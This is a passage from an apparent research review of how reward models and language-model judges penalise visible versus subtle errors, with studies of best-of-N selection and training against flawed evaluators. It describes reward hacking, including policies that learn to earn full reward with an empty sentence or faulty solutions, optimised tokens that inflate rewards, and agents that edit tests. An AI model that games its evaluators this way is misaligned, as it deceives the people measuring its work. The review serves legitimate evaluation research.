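RM-Bench also doesn't measure how subtle its errors are. The examples that showed GPT-4o how to corrupt chat answers include a sentence that credits the theory of relativity to Isaac Newton and another that lists Ubuntu, an operating system, among web browsers. Many readers would notice both without checking. Other errors are hard to notice. One coding task requires a function that rounds halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15. The wrong answer uses Python's built-in rounding function and says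 it rounds this way, but that function turns 14.5 into 14. High normal accuracy could come mostly from obvious errors like the Newton one.

Even the same-style pairs differ in length. In the chat set, detailed wrong answers average 406 tokens and detailed correct ones 351, and the formatted versions show a similar difference. A reward model that favors longer answers will therefore get some normal comparisons wrong even if it detects the error. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) notes that leftover style differences also distort the normal results of scorers that combine several attributes, and that those that penalize length can also fail on easy pairs, where the correct answer is longer.

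RM-Bench varies only two style features, length and Markdown. Liu and colleagues mention other biases they found, such as one reward model's strong preference for code without any explanation. Training a reward model to ignore length and formatting may leave such biases unchanged.

### Rewording and restyling

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of changes on 26 reward models, using RM-Bench's answers. Five of the changes are to the prompt, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link at the end. The other five are to the answers: synonyms for key words, greater length, Markdown, translation into another language, and the last three combined.

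They measure how confidently a reward model prefers the correct answer, using σ(r(correct) − r(wrong)). The loss for each pair is the confidence before the change minus the confidence after it. The effect size is the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses. To judge whether a loss could be due to chance, they randomly flip the signs of the losses many times and count how often the result is at least as large as the observed one.

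On the chat pairs, the changes had these effects.

| Change to the answers | Models with a significant loss of confidence | Effect size for V2-Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 4 of 26 | −0.38 |
| Markdown | 9 of 26 | −0.49 |
| Synonyms | 20 of 26 | 0.45 |
| Translation | 22 of 26 | 0.55 |

The negative numbers mean that V2-Llama-3.1-8B's confidence rose when the answers were longer or formatted. Its confidence fell when only the choice of words changed, even though it handled the two style features in RM-Bench almost perfectly. Zang and colleagues conclude that reward models may rely more on matching words than on meaning.

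That conclusion is plausible, but replacing a word with a synonym is a risky control edit. The correct and wrong answers about Schrödinger's cat differ by one technical word, and replacing it with a near-synonym could blur the distinction being tested. The effect size also doesn't show how far confidence fell. If confidence fell by between one and three percentage points on every pair, the effect size would be large even if no ranking changed.

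Zang and colleagues found much smaller losses in mathematics and code, and describe reward models as robust there. An alternative explanation is that many of these models could barely distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones in those areas to begin with, so they had little confidence to lose.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looked for changes that reverse a reward model's ranking of two answers. It started from pairs that the model ranked correctly, found the words to which the reward was most sensitive, and had GPT-4o reword the answers at those points without changing the meaning, repeating this until the ranking flipped. The method succeeded on some pairs for all four reward models tested, including V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

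The study also added stock sentences to answers. On the question of when the Declaration of Independence was signed, one reward model correctly ranked 2 August 1776 above the popular answer, 4 July. The ranking reversed after the researchers added a warning to the correct answer that it might be misleading and a remark to the wrong answer that it was helpful and safe. A reader might also trust an answer less if it carried such a warning, so the rewording is the cleaner test. In both tests, the study kept only pairs that the reward model first ranked correctly and then reversed, so it shows that such reversals exist but not how common they are.

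To study the models' internals, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts a model's activations into a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. For V2-Llama-3.1-8B on pairs about harmful requests, a classifier could tell reworded pairs from the originals 94.6% of the time using these features, compared with 50.9% using the raw activations. The classifier may partly have recognised GPT-4o's writing style. Suppressing the features that rewording had made more active provides better evidence, because it restored the right ranking in 29.5% of the reworded pairs. It also broke the ranking in 14.2% of the original pairs, so those features carried useful information too.

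None of this shows that hidden errors are especially easy to outweigh. Showing that would require running the same search on pairs with visible flaws. If a few synonyms could make a reward model prefer an answer with a false date, but no rewording could make it prefer one that broke off halfway, the model must penalize the visible flaw more.

Reward models' preference for certain styles would do less harm if it changed to suit the request. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses prompts that each call for one of four differently styled answers, such as a terse legal definition of armed robbery or a chatty explanation for teenagers. The best of 24 model configurations chose the fitting answer in 70% of pairs, but ranked it first among the four only 49% of the time.

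### Equally good answers, different scores

A small penalty for an error is a bigger problem if rewards also vary a lot between sound answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses questions with several right answers to measure how often a good answer outscores a bad one by more than a tolerance ε, and how often two equally good or equally bad answers score within ε of each other. The tolerance is a tenth of the spread of rewards for the question.

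| Reward model | Good answer scores higher than bad | Equal answers score about the same |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% |

In one example, the task is to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Skywork V1 gives Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, a score of −1.3, and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, gets −18.8, which is higher than Farah's score. The two correct answers differ by 18 points.

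Viswanathan and colleagues show mathematically that a reward model can have perfect ranking accuracy and still give equally good answers different rewards. Suppose each step in quality adds s points to the reward, and noise adds or subtracts up to s/2, with every value equally likely. A better answer then always outscores a worse one, but the rewards for two equally good answers differ by more than εs with probability (1 − ε)². For example, they differ by more than 0.1s 81% of the time.

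The proof assumes that every difference in quality changes the reward by at least one full step. A subtle error that labellers usually miss may change it by much less. If the error lowers the reward by only 0.2s under the same noise, the sound answer wins 1 − 0.8²/2 = 68% of comparisons.

The first column of the table is also evidence against the strongest version of the suspicion, that reward models punish only conspicuous flaws. A reader may have to look up a name in a short answer to know it is wrong, yet these models nearly always score answers with a wrong name below correct ones. They do much worse when the error is one word or one step in a long, otherwise correct answer.

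### Whether anyone has tested the question directly

No published study appears to have tested preference-trained reward models on visible and hidden flaws that informed people had rated as equally harmful. The closest is a test in *Long-form RewardBench* that plants factual errors or harmful content in long answers, but it doesn't match the two for severity. Accuracy depended on where the error was, and reward models that output only a number handled long answers better than those that write out a judgement.

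Comparing categories within existing benchmarks doesn't settle the matter either, because the categories differ in topic, difficulty and available training data as well as in how visible the flaws are. The results also seem to conflict. On RM-Bench, all of the top 20 models of 2024 did better on safety, where bad answers are usually easier to recognise, than on mathematics. The Skywork model scored 95.7% on safety and 60.6% on mathematics. RewardBench 2 has a category for precise instructions, where the bad answers break an explicit requirement in the prompt. A reader can find these violations without outside knowledge, and some are obvious at a glance. Yet all 20 models that *Skywork-Reward-V2* compares do worse on this category than on factual errors, including the 40M version, which scored 67.8% on precise instructions and 87.9% on factual errors.

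The indirect evidence suggests that most reward models of 2024 penalized hidden errors so lightly that length and formatting could cancel the penalty, and small models from 2025 still come close to this. The strongest reward models reliably penalize the errors in RM-Bench, so not all reward models miss subtle errors. It is unknown whether reward models subtract more for a visible flaw than for a hidden error that does the same harm. Models trained on ordinary, unchecked labels probably do, because their labellers miss many hidden errors but few visible ones. There is little basis for a guess either way about a model such as the 40M version, whose training data went through far more checking.

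A direct test would be cheap because RM-Bench already contains half the material. Each of its chat questions has a correct answer and a copy with a planted error. A researcher would need to add a third version with a visible flaw, have informed raters match the two flaws for how harmful they are, and make the control edits. Running a few hundred answers through an 8-billion-parameter reward model costs almost nothing compared with training one, so the main expense would be the raters.

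## Results for step-level reward models and language-model judges

Step-level reward models and language-model judges can examine an answer piece by piece, so they have more chances to catch a hidden error than a reward model that outputs only one number. In tests, they catch some of these errors but miss many, and they also overlook some flaws that people notice immediately.

### Step-level reward models

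In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two step-level reward models for mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B. They had GPT-4o alter questions or their worked solutions in eight ways and recorded how much the reward fell. Both models score each step between 0 and 1. The Qwen model looks for the first wrong step, so the researchers used the lowest step score as the solution's reward. The Skywork model estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, so they used the last step's score.

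| Change | Average drop, Qwen | Average drop, Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Steps reworded | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Steps made wordier | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Steps made shorter | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Order changed within a step | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Question replaced by an unrelated one | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Unsupported assumption added to a step | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| Question removed | 0.07 | 0.20 |

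Rewording a solution moved the reward by less than 0.1 in the vast majority of cases. Rewording was a control edit, and nobody tested a garbled step or a broken formula, so this result is not evidence of leniency towards visible defects. The drops for harmless edits may also be slightly too small, because the researchers reviewed by hand the pairs in which the reward moved by more than 0.5 and excluded those with a confounding factor.

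Tiwari and colleagues conclude that the Skywork model detects when a solution belongs to a different question but reacts weakly to a planted assumption, while the Qwen model does the reverse. The averages only partly support this. The Qwen model reacted more strongly than the Skywork model to both changes, and more weakly only when the question was missing. The paper also reports that the Skywork model's drops for unrelated questions peak at about 0.8. With an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, at most 15% of the solutions can have lost that much, so the reported peak and these figures can't both be right.

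If the averages are right, both models penalized a conspicuous flaw less than a subtle one. In the paper's example of an unrelated question, a solution about Jeff's walk to work appears under a question about the length of a red rope, so the mismatch is obvious. When the researchers instead changed the numbers in Jeff's question, a reader had to compare figures to notice that the solution still used the old distance. Neither solution answers its question, but both models lowered the score more than twice as much for the wrong numbers. Perhaps the solutions that such models learn from often contain copying errors but rarely answer a different question.

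The results for planted assumptions are harder to interpret. One example adds "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to a step. If the solution still reaches the right answer, a model that estimates the chance of reaching it should hardly lower its score, so the Skywork model's drop of 0.15 is not necessarily an oversight. The Qwen model's rewards fell by 0.78 on average, but many fell by a full point while a substantial share barely moved.

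### Flaws that people see and judges ignore

In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) planted 22 kinds of flaw in answers written by GPT-4 Turbo, and graduate students checked the results. The judges are now outdated, but the study is still useful because it tested the same judges on incoherence, misspelling and false facts. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo, acting as the judge, missed each kind.

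| Planted flaw | Judge scores one answer | Judge compares it with the original | Judge scores it with the original as a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoherence | 10% | 8% | 2% |
| Grammar mistakes | 57% | 64% | 11% |
| Spelling mistakes | 80% | 93% | 14% |
| Factual errors, six types | 54% | 42% | 11% |
| Calculation errors | 23% | 27% | 4% |

A "miss" means something different in each column. A judge scoring one answer at a time misses a flaw if it scores the flawed answer no lower than the original. A judge comparing the two answers misses the flaw unless it picks the original in both orders, so a tie counts as a miss. A judge given a reference misses the flaw only if it gives the flawed answer full marks. The captions for the reference results state this last rule backwards, but the counts make sense only with the rule as given here.

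In all three columns, the judge nearly always caught incoherence, and it missed spelling mistakes more often than factual errors. Gemini 1.5 Pro, scoring one answer at a time, showed the same order, missing 9% of incoherent answers, 73% of factual errors and 82% of spelling mistakes. Misspelled words are conspicuous to a reader, but these judges evidently either didn't notice them or didn't count them against the answer.

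Some of the misses were due to leniency, with the judge mentioning an error but leaving the score unchanged. According to GPT-3.5 Turbo's classification of the judge's explanations, this happened in 11 of the 80 missed spelling cases and 21 of the 260 missed factual ones. Spelling mistakes also do little harm, so it is reasonable for a judge to ignore them while penalizing false facts. The worrying comparison is between incoherence and false facts, though Doddapaneni and colleagues didn't match those for severity either.

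When scoring one answer at a time, the judge also changed its score for 29% of the control edits, which altered nothing important. If all those changes were reductions, d′ is about 1.8 for incoherence, 0.4 for factual errors and −0.3 for spelling mistakes. The value for spelling is probably negative because many control edits paraphrased a whole answer, which is a much larger change than misspelling a few words.

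A reference answer made the judge much better at catching errors but also stricter, and it withheld full marks from 37% of the control edits. With a reference, Llama 3 70B missed only 1% of factual errors but withheld full marks from 87% of the control edits.

A judge's scores can drop only slightly even when the spelling is far worse than this. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, altered random characters in 545 short test answers and rescored them with a system based on GPT-5 models. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score fell from 3.11 for the original answers to 2.98 with 30% of characters altered, a rate at which about five out of six five-letter words contain an error. The score fell to 2.80 at 35% and 2.24 at 40%, where the text starts to look like random letters.

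Walsh and Ivan work for the company that built this system. The company designed it to ignore spelling because the test measures skills such as teamwork. The result shows that developers can build a judge that barely penalizes a glaring flaw, but not that judges do this by default. Pasting the whole answer in twice, an obvious flaw, lowered the average score by 0.29 points. The experiment included no false statements, so it can't show whether the system penalizes those more.

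### Bugs that are harder to notice

Code allows a better comparison, because a contest's tests treat visible and hidden bugs alike. Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, took 134 programs that a programming contest had accepted and planted one bug per copy. From hardest to easiest to notice, the four types were:

- an integer type too small to hold large values
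- a comparison that is off by one at its boundary
- a loop that skips its last pass
- a subtraction in place of an addition.

They also made control edits by adding a comment or replacing i++ with the equivalent ++i in a loop header. Four judges then estimated the probability that the contest would accept each version. The main results include only programs whose original version the judge rated at 50% or more, because a low rating can't fall much further when a bug is added.

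All four judges lowered their estimates more for bugs that are easier to notice. The average drop for the integer type bug was 0.22 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.40 to 0.45 for the other judges. The average drop for the subtraction bug was between 0.67 and 0.87. The rank correlation between a bug's visibility and the drop was modest, ranging from 0.25 to 0.37 across judges.

Amin and colleagues call their scale "severity", although it ranks how easy a bug is to notice. Severity and visibility are hard to separate for someone using the program, since subtracting instead of adding ruins almost every result, while an integer type that is too small fails only on large values. But the judges had to predict the contest's verdict, and one failed test is enough for rejection. All bugs that fail at least one test are equally serious by that standard, so the larger drops for visible bugs look like an effect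 of visibility.

The small average drop for the least visible bugs may partly be due to equivalent mutants, which are changes that don't affect what a program does. The contest's tests run only inside its own system, so nobody ran the altered programs. A smaller integer type, for example, does no harm in a program that never handles large values. Equivalent mutants can't easily explain why Gemini's drop was only about half the size of the other judges', because the judges scored mostly the same programs. Gemini at least probably overlooked real bugs of this kind.

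The next table compares how well the judges assessed real contest submissions with how well they detected planted bugs. The second column shows how often an accepted submission got a higher estimate than a rejected one. The third shows how often a planted bug lowered the estimate more than a control edit did. Chance is 0.5 in both columns. The last two columns show how often the estimate fell by more than 0.05.

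| Judge | Real submissions | Planted bugs | Bugs that lowered the estimate | Control edits that lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 78% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.92 | 0.85 | 76% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.77 | 0.75 | 56% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 69% | 1% |

On real submissions Gemini scored 0.77 and Claude 0.70, a difference that could be due to chance. On planted bugs Claude was clearly better, at 0.84 against 0.75, and it almost never reacted to a harmless edit. The judges saw parts of the participants' chat logs for the real submissions but not for the planted bugs. Without the logs, Gemini scored 0.73 and Claude 0.62 on real submissions, so the change in ranking between the two tests doesn't depend on the logs.

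A judge's accuracy on ordinary work therefore poorly predicts whether it will notice one wrong character in an otherwise correct program. Of the 359 rejected submissions, 147 were too slow, and a judge can recognise a slow method without reading every comparison sign. None of the planted bugs resembles that kind of failure.

Formal proofs are an even stricter test, because a program called a proof assistant can check every step. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues, 2026) pairs 250 correct proofs in the proof language Lean with wrong ones. Some of the wrong proofs differ from a correct one by a single variable, and others contain Python code instead of a Lean proof. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, gave the correct proof a higher score in 70.1% of pairs. When shown both proofs together, it chose the correct one in both orders only 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

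Models built to write Lean proofs did badly as judges of proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B scored the correct proof higher in only 13.7% of pairs. Ties count as failures, so it did not necessarily prefer the wrong proof in most pairs. Lean's checker rejects all the wrong proofs, including those with an error in a single variable.

### Errors that show only when two passages are compared

A reader of a long document may miss an error because the evidence for it is pages apart. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each error contradicts something elsewhere in the paper or breaks a statistical convention, so a careful reviewer could find it. Two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, then reviewed the papers.

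They found 12.1% of the errors. Invalid statistical claims were the easiest to catch, such as a claim that a method "significantly outperforms" a baseline with p = 0.08, which is above the usual limit of 0.05. Reading only the text, Pixtral-Large caught 67% of these and Qwen caught 28%. For numbers in the abstract or introduction that disagree with the results, the rates were 36% and 1%. Neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a sentence saying that accuracy gets worse with depth when the tables show it improving.

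A reviewer can spot the invalid p-value from a single sentence, but has to check a table or a distant paragraph to find the other errors. The ranking therefore follows how much checking an error takes. It doesn't seem to follow harm. Nobody rated the errors for severity, but a reversed trend would probably mislead readers more than a misused "significantly".

Adding an instruction to check numbers and figures against the rest of the paper raised the detection rate to 22.2%. Alharbi does not report how many false complaints the models made, so they may have become better at finding errors or just more likely to object. Giving them the figures as well as the text made detection worse and raised the scores, by up to 0.9 points out of 10 for Qwen.

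The models' scores hardly reflected the quality of the papers to begin with. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 and clear acceptances 6.8, but both models, when given only the text, gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. Scores that differ so little between weak and strong papers are unlikely to fall much because of one false number.

### Errors that the answer alone cannot reveal

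Some errors can't be detected from the answer alone. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), a user asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. A judge given only this reply found no errors in three attempts. When also given the passages, it identified one that gives a range of $100–$300 per square foot.

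No evaluator could have detected this error from the reply alone, because the same words would be correct if the passages didn't mention the cost. A reward r(x, y) depends only on the prompt x and the answer y. If x doesn't include the source, the reward is the same whether the reply is true or false, so the error doesn't reduce it. Better labels, a larger network or longer reasoning wouldn't change this. Any visible flaw that lowers the reward therefore reduces it more than this kind of hidden error does, however much harm the error causes.

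Most errors are less extreme, because an evaluator may know something about the subject or notice that a claim is implausible. Kumar and colleagues measured how much the source adds by giving the same judge the same text with and without it. The results are in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of flawed items the judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing gives 0.5.

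| Task | Without the source | With the source |
|---|---|---|
| Checking single claims, three judges | 0.565–0.587 | 0.775–0.795 |
| News summaries | 0.565 | 0.769 |
| Short answers to questions | 0.645 | 0.852 |
| Replies in a dialogue | 0.614 | 0.639 |
| Summaries of long documents | 0.689 | 0.700 |

The three judges in the first row were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini, but without the source the three differed by at most 0.022. Even the worst judge with the source did far better than any judge without it. Three models are too few to rule out a judge that does well without the source, but a developer choosing between a better judge and better access to evidence should improve access to evidence first.

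The contest-code study found something similar. In an earlier run, Amin and colleagues gave the judges only each problem's number. Adding the full problem statement raised the judges' scores on real submissions by 0.13 to 0.30.

In the news summaries, giving the judge the source article helped by reducing false alarms. Without the article, the judge flagged 93% of false sentences but also 80% of true ones. With the article, it flagged about 84% of false sentences and 31% of true ones.

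Kumar and colleagues also tested whether providing the source helps most with errors that can't be detected from the answer alone. Before scoring, they classified 49 kinds of error by how much of the evidence lies outside the answer. Providing the source raised the share of errors found by an average of 21 percentage points when all the evidence was outside the answer, but lowered it by 10 points when all the evidence was in the answer. One would expect this pattern if the first group of errors is missed because the evidence is missing.

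Kumar and colleagues call the relationship fragile. It weakens when they exclude two sets of translations in which seeing the source made the judge worse, perhaps by distracting it from errors in the wording. Some of the underlying figures also depend on how a complaint is matched to an error. In one dataset, the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91% when a language model did the matching, but a stricter method based on quoted text gave 95% without the source and 92% with it. The researchers, who work for the company Hosho, had set numerical targets for 81 of their predictions before running the tests, and only 32 met them. The results for single claims don't depend on matching, so they are the safest evidence in the study.

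Checking an answer for consistency cannot replace checking it against its source, because a consistent answer can still contradict the source throughout. When Kumar and colleagues added a search for internal contradictions to a judge that did not have the source, the share of errors it found fell from 65% to 30%.

Giving a judge a correct answer for comparison can help or hurt, depending on the task. For questions with a single right answer, it raised balanced accuracy to 0.919, a better result than giving the judge the source. For news summaries, adding a good human-written summary to the article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, because the judge started flagging true sentences that the human summary had left out. This is a reason to be careful with the large gains from reference answers in the study by Doddapaneni and colleagues. Their reference was the original version of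 the answer they had corrupted, so the judge could find the flaw by looking for differences, but a developer who had such a reference for every answer would have little need for a judge.

Having the source doesn't guarantee that a judge will use it. In dialogue and long documents, the gains from providing it were only 0.025 and 0.011. Length may be part of the problem, and a judge seldom needs the whole source. In another test, a judge that saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, 11% of the source, found 91% of the errors, compared with 93% when it saw everything. It also made slightly more false complaints, 3.7 per sound answer instead of 3.4.

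## What happens when a capable model is trained or selected against the score

Developers use evaluators to choose which answers users see and which answers a policy learns to write. If an evaluator catches most conspicuous flaws but few subtle errors, subtle errors will make up a larger share of the flaws that users see.

### What a filter leaves behind

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 answers, of which 200 have a conspicuous flaw, 200 have a subtle error and 600 are sound. A filter rejects 95% of the answers with conspicuous flaws, 40% of those with subtle errors and 10% of the sound ones. These are the same rates as for the invented evaluator used earlier to explain sensitivity.

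| Type of answer | Written | Rejected | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous flaw | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Subtle error | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Sound | 600 | 60 | 540 |
| Total | 1,000 | 330 | 670 |

The filter cuts the share of flawed answers from 40% to 19%, but nearly all of the improvement is in conspicuous flaws, which fall from 20% of answers to 1.5%. Subtle errors fall only from 20% to 18%, so they now make up 92% of all flaws instead of half.

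Filtering also gives readers less warning of subtle errors, because they would see only one conspicuous flaw for every twelve subtle errors, down from one for each. Anyone who judges a system by the mistakes they notice will think it has improved far more than it has.

A second filter with the same rates would lower the share of answers with subtle errors to 13% if its misses were independent of the first filter's. If it missed exactly the same errors, it would catch none of the 120 that remain. Language-model judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a study of training against such judges, most of the other judges rejected 61–88% of the correct answers that a given judge had rejected, but only 16–36% of the correct answers it had accepted. These mistakes are false alarms, so they don't show how much judges' misses overlap, but they are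 a reason not to assume independence.

### What training adds

A filter can only remove answers that the policy already writes. Training changes how often the policy writes each kind of answer, so over many rounds an answer that the original policy almost never gave can become common.

In the first section's formula, the policy that best meets the usual training objective multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e^(reward difference/τ), where a smaller τ means stronger optimisation. The table applies this formula to the same 1,000 answers, using rewards from the earlier calculation, in which labellers notice a subtle error 20% of the time. The error lowers the reward by 0.41 points if the labellers who miss it guess, and raises it by 0.24 if 70% of them prefer the flawed answer's style.

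| Strength of optimisation | Answers with a subtle error, if it costs 0.41 | Answers with a subtle error, if it earns 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| τ = 1 | 18% | 30% |
| τ = 0.2 | 4% | 53% |
| τ = 0.1 | under 1% | 79% |

Conspicuous flaws fall below 1% in every row with training. Subtle errors become rarer or more common depending on the sign of the net penalty. Strong optimisation eventually removes an error that carries even a small penalty, unless something else about the flawed answer raises its score by more than the error lowers it. In that case, stronger optimisation makes the error more common.

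The formula also assumes that the policy can write a sound answer. On problems that are too hard for it, the policy may be able to earn reward only through appearance. *What Broke & Why* describes a policy that earns points both for getting the final number right and for putting it in a box. The policy soon learns to box its answers, but its accuracy stays near zero.

A more capable policy can be right more often, but it can also find more ways to score well while being wrong. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) cites 2022 work by Pan and colleagues in which the gap between measured and true reward grew as the optimiser became more capable.

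### Choosing the best of many answers

Best-of-N selection favours extreme scores, and extreme scores tend to contain large errors. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the average amount by which the winner's score is too high, for normally distributed quality and error:

overestimate = √(V(1 − λ)) · m_N.

Here V is the variance of the scoring error, λ is the share of the score's variance that reflects true quality, and m_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. If quality and error both have a variance of 1, then λ is 0.5, and the winner's score is too high by 1.1 points with 10 answers and by 1.8 with 100.

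In this example the winner's true quality rises by the same amounts, so the score overstates the improvement without reversing it. Quality falls as N grows only if bad answers are over-represented among the highest scores. Suppose 80% of answers are correct, with rewards that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 1. The wrong answers average 0 but have a standard deviation of 2, because some are unusually polished. Wrong answers then make up 13% of those scoring above 1, 42% of those above 3 and 81% of those above 4. Mild selection therefore reduces the share of wrong answers from the original 20%, but severe selection increases it.

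*From Curiosity to Caution* measured this kind of decline. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated up to 512 answers per question, and the researchers kept the one that scored highest on a reward model trained on data from the OpenAssistant project.

| Test | Accuracy at the best N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
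| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

On BigBench-Hard, choosing the answer that most resembled the policy's usual mathematics answers, without using the reward, gave 22.1% at N = 512. The highest rewards evidently went to bad answers.

In one of the paper's examples, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. David therefore does 100 pounds and Raymond 200, a difference of 100. Of 1,000 answers, the one with the highest reward works through the problem in numbered steps but takes half of David's amount instead of half of Sarah's, and gets a difference of 50. A reader could easily miss this mistake because the rest of the calculation follows correctly from it.

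The same answer also breaks an explicit instruction to put the final number after four hash signs, so the reward model overlooked an easily visible flaw as well as a hidden error. If the program that checked the answers relied on the hash signs, it may have marked some correct answers wrong, and part of the decline in accuracy would then be due to formatting.

A reward model's accuracy on ordinary preference pairs may give no warning of such a decline. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) tested robot controllers that search for the action with the highest learned reward. Searching harder cut the true return by up to 76%, although the reward models still predicted 75–97% of held-out preference labels correctly. With human labels, the robot opened a drawer in none of 20 runs, while the policy the search started from opened it in all 10.

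Selection works better when the judge is strong and may decline to choose. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), a judge picked from several candidate answers or replied that none was correct. Its picks were right 96.5% of the time on GSM8K, 89.6% on MATH-500 and 98.1% on JEEBench, a set of engineering entrance exam questions. It declined to choose on 15%, 50% and 68%, respectively, of the questions where the candidates disagreed. Best-of-N with an ordinary reward model always returns one of the candidates.

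*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) also found little harm from selection. A model chose among possible actions at each turn of a computer task, and a judge found reward hacking in only 17 of 2,300 attempts that passed the final tests, with no significant increase over ordinary sampling. The judge looked for violations such as editing the tests or copying the reference solution, so a program with a bug that the tests missed would not have counted as reward hacking.

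### Training against a flawed evaluator

Tiwari and colleagues showed in static tests that two step-level reward models barely react to rewording. They also trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, against such models, using problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for school students. The policy's only reward was the step-level model's score, and they ran the training with two different reward models.

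| | Skywork, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 | Reached 1.0 within 100 steps |
| Accuracy | Near zero, peaking at 3–4% | Fell to 0% |
| What the policy learned to write | Elaborate but faulty solutions | One sentence with no mathematics |

The paper's summary combines the two runs when it reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. In the Qwen run, the policy ended up answering with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That reward model looks for the first wrong step, and a sentence that makes no mathematical claim doesn't contain one. A person would reject this answer at a glance. Training leaves in the flaws that the evaluator misses, which can be obvious to people.

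To find out how much of the gain in the Skywork run came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 contest, keeping the mathematics the same. Training had raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641. Rewording lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain.

The other 57% doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, because the reward model may give higher scores to some faulty arguments that seem plausible however they are worded. The 43% is also uncertain, because rewording might slightly lower the reward of any text, and the comparison has no control in which the original policy's solutions are also reworded. The static tests suggest that this effect is small, at about 0.02 for the larger Skywork model. Ordinary rewording is a limited test, though, because a reward model whose scores hardly changed under it may still have favoured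 a style that the policy learned in training.

Accuracy was near zero throughout the Skywork run, so training had almost no correct solutions to reinforce. The contest has 30 problems a year, so 3–4% accuracy means solving about one. The experiment shows what can happen when a policy cannot do the task, but not that the same reward models would make a competent policy worse.

Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for text that would inflate the rewards of wrong solutions. Adding 100 optimised tokens raised the average reward on eight new solutions from 0.31 to 0.92 for the small Skywork model, but only from 0.32 to 0.38 for the larger version. The Qwen model's average fell from 0.29 to 0.25, yet the policy reached that model's maximum reward within 100 training steps. A reward model can therefore resist this attack and still be exploited during training.

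*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison, because its policy could already do much of the task and an exact verifier scored every answer. The policy's true score started at 0.731. After 150 steps of training against the exact verifier, it averaged 0.871 over two runs. After 150 steps against a deliberately weakened verifier, the policy scored 0.940 on that verifier, but its true score had fallen to 0.667.

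The drop from 0.731 to 0.667 is modest for a test with 96 cases, but the gap between 0.667 and 0.871 is large. Early in training, the policy began using citations differently than in any other run, but its answers stayed a normal length, so a developer watching only for longer answers would have missed the change. Rewarding only the final outcome did not work well either. It provided no learning signal in 137 of the 150 steps, and the true score ended at 0.714.

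Policies can also learn factual errors this way. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, training against a language-model judge at its default threshold taught policies 7–19 wrong answers per 100 training questions, all of which the judge had rewarded. With a much stricter threshold, the policies learned only about one wrong answer per 100 questions, but they also withheld correct answers they could have given to 20–44 of every 100 new questions. As with the invented evaluator, the stricter threshold prevented errors but did not make the judge better at recognising them.

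A policy can improve overall while making more of the errors that its evaluator misses. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an experiment by Luo and colleagues in which training a robot against a learned reward raised its success rate by 10.2 percentage points but also raised failures involving the wrong object by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion instead raised the success rate without significantly increasing wrong-object failures.

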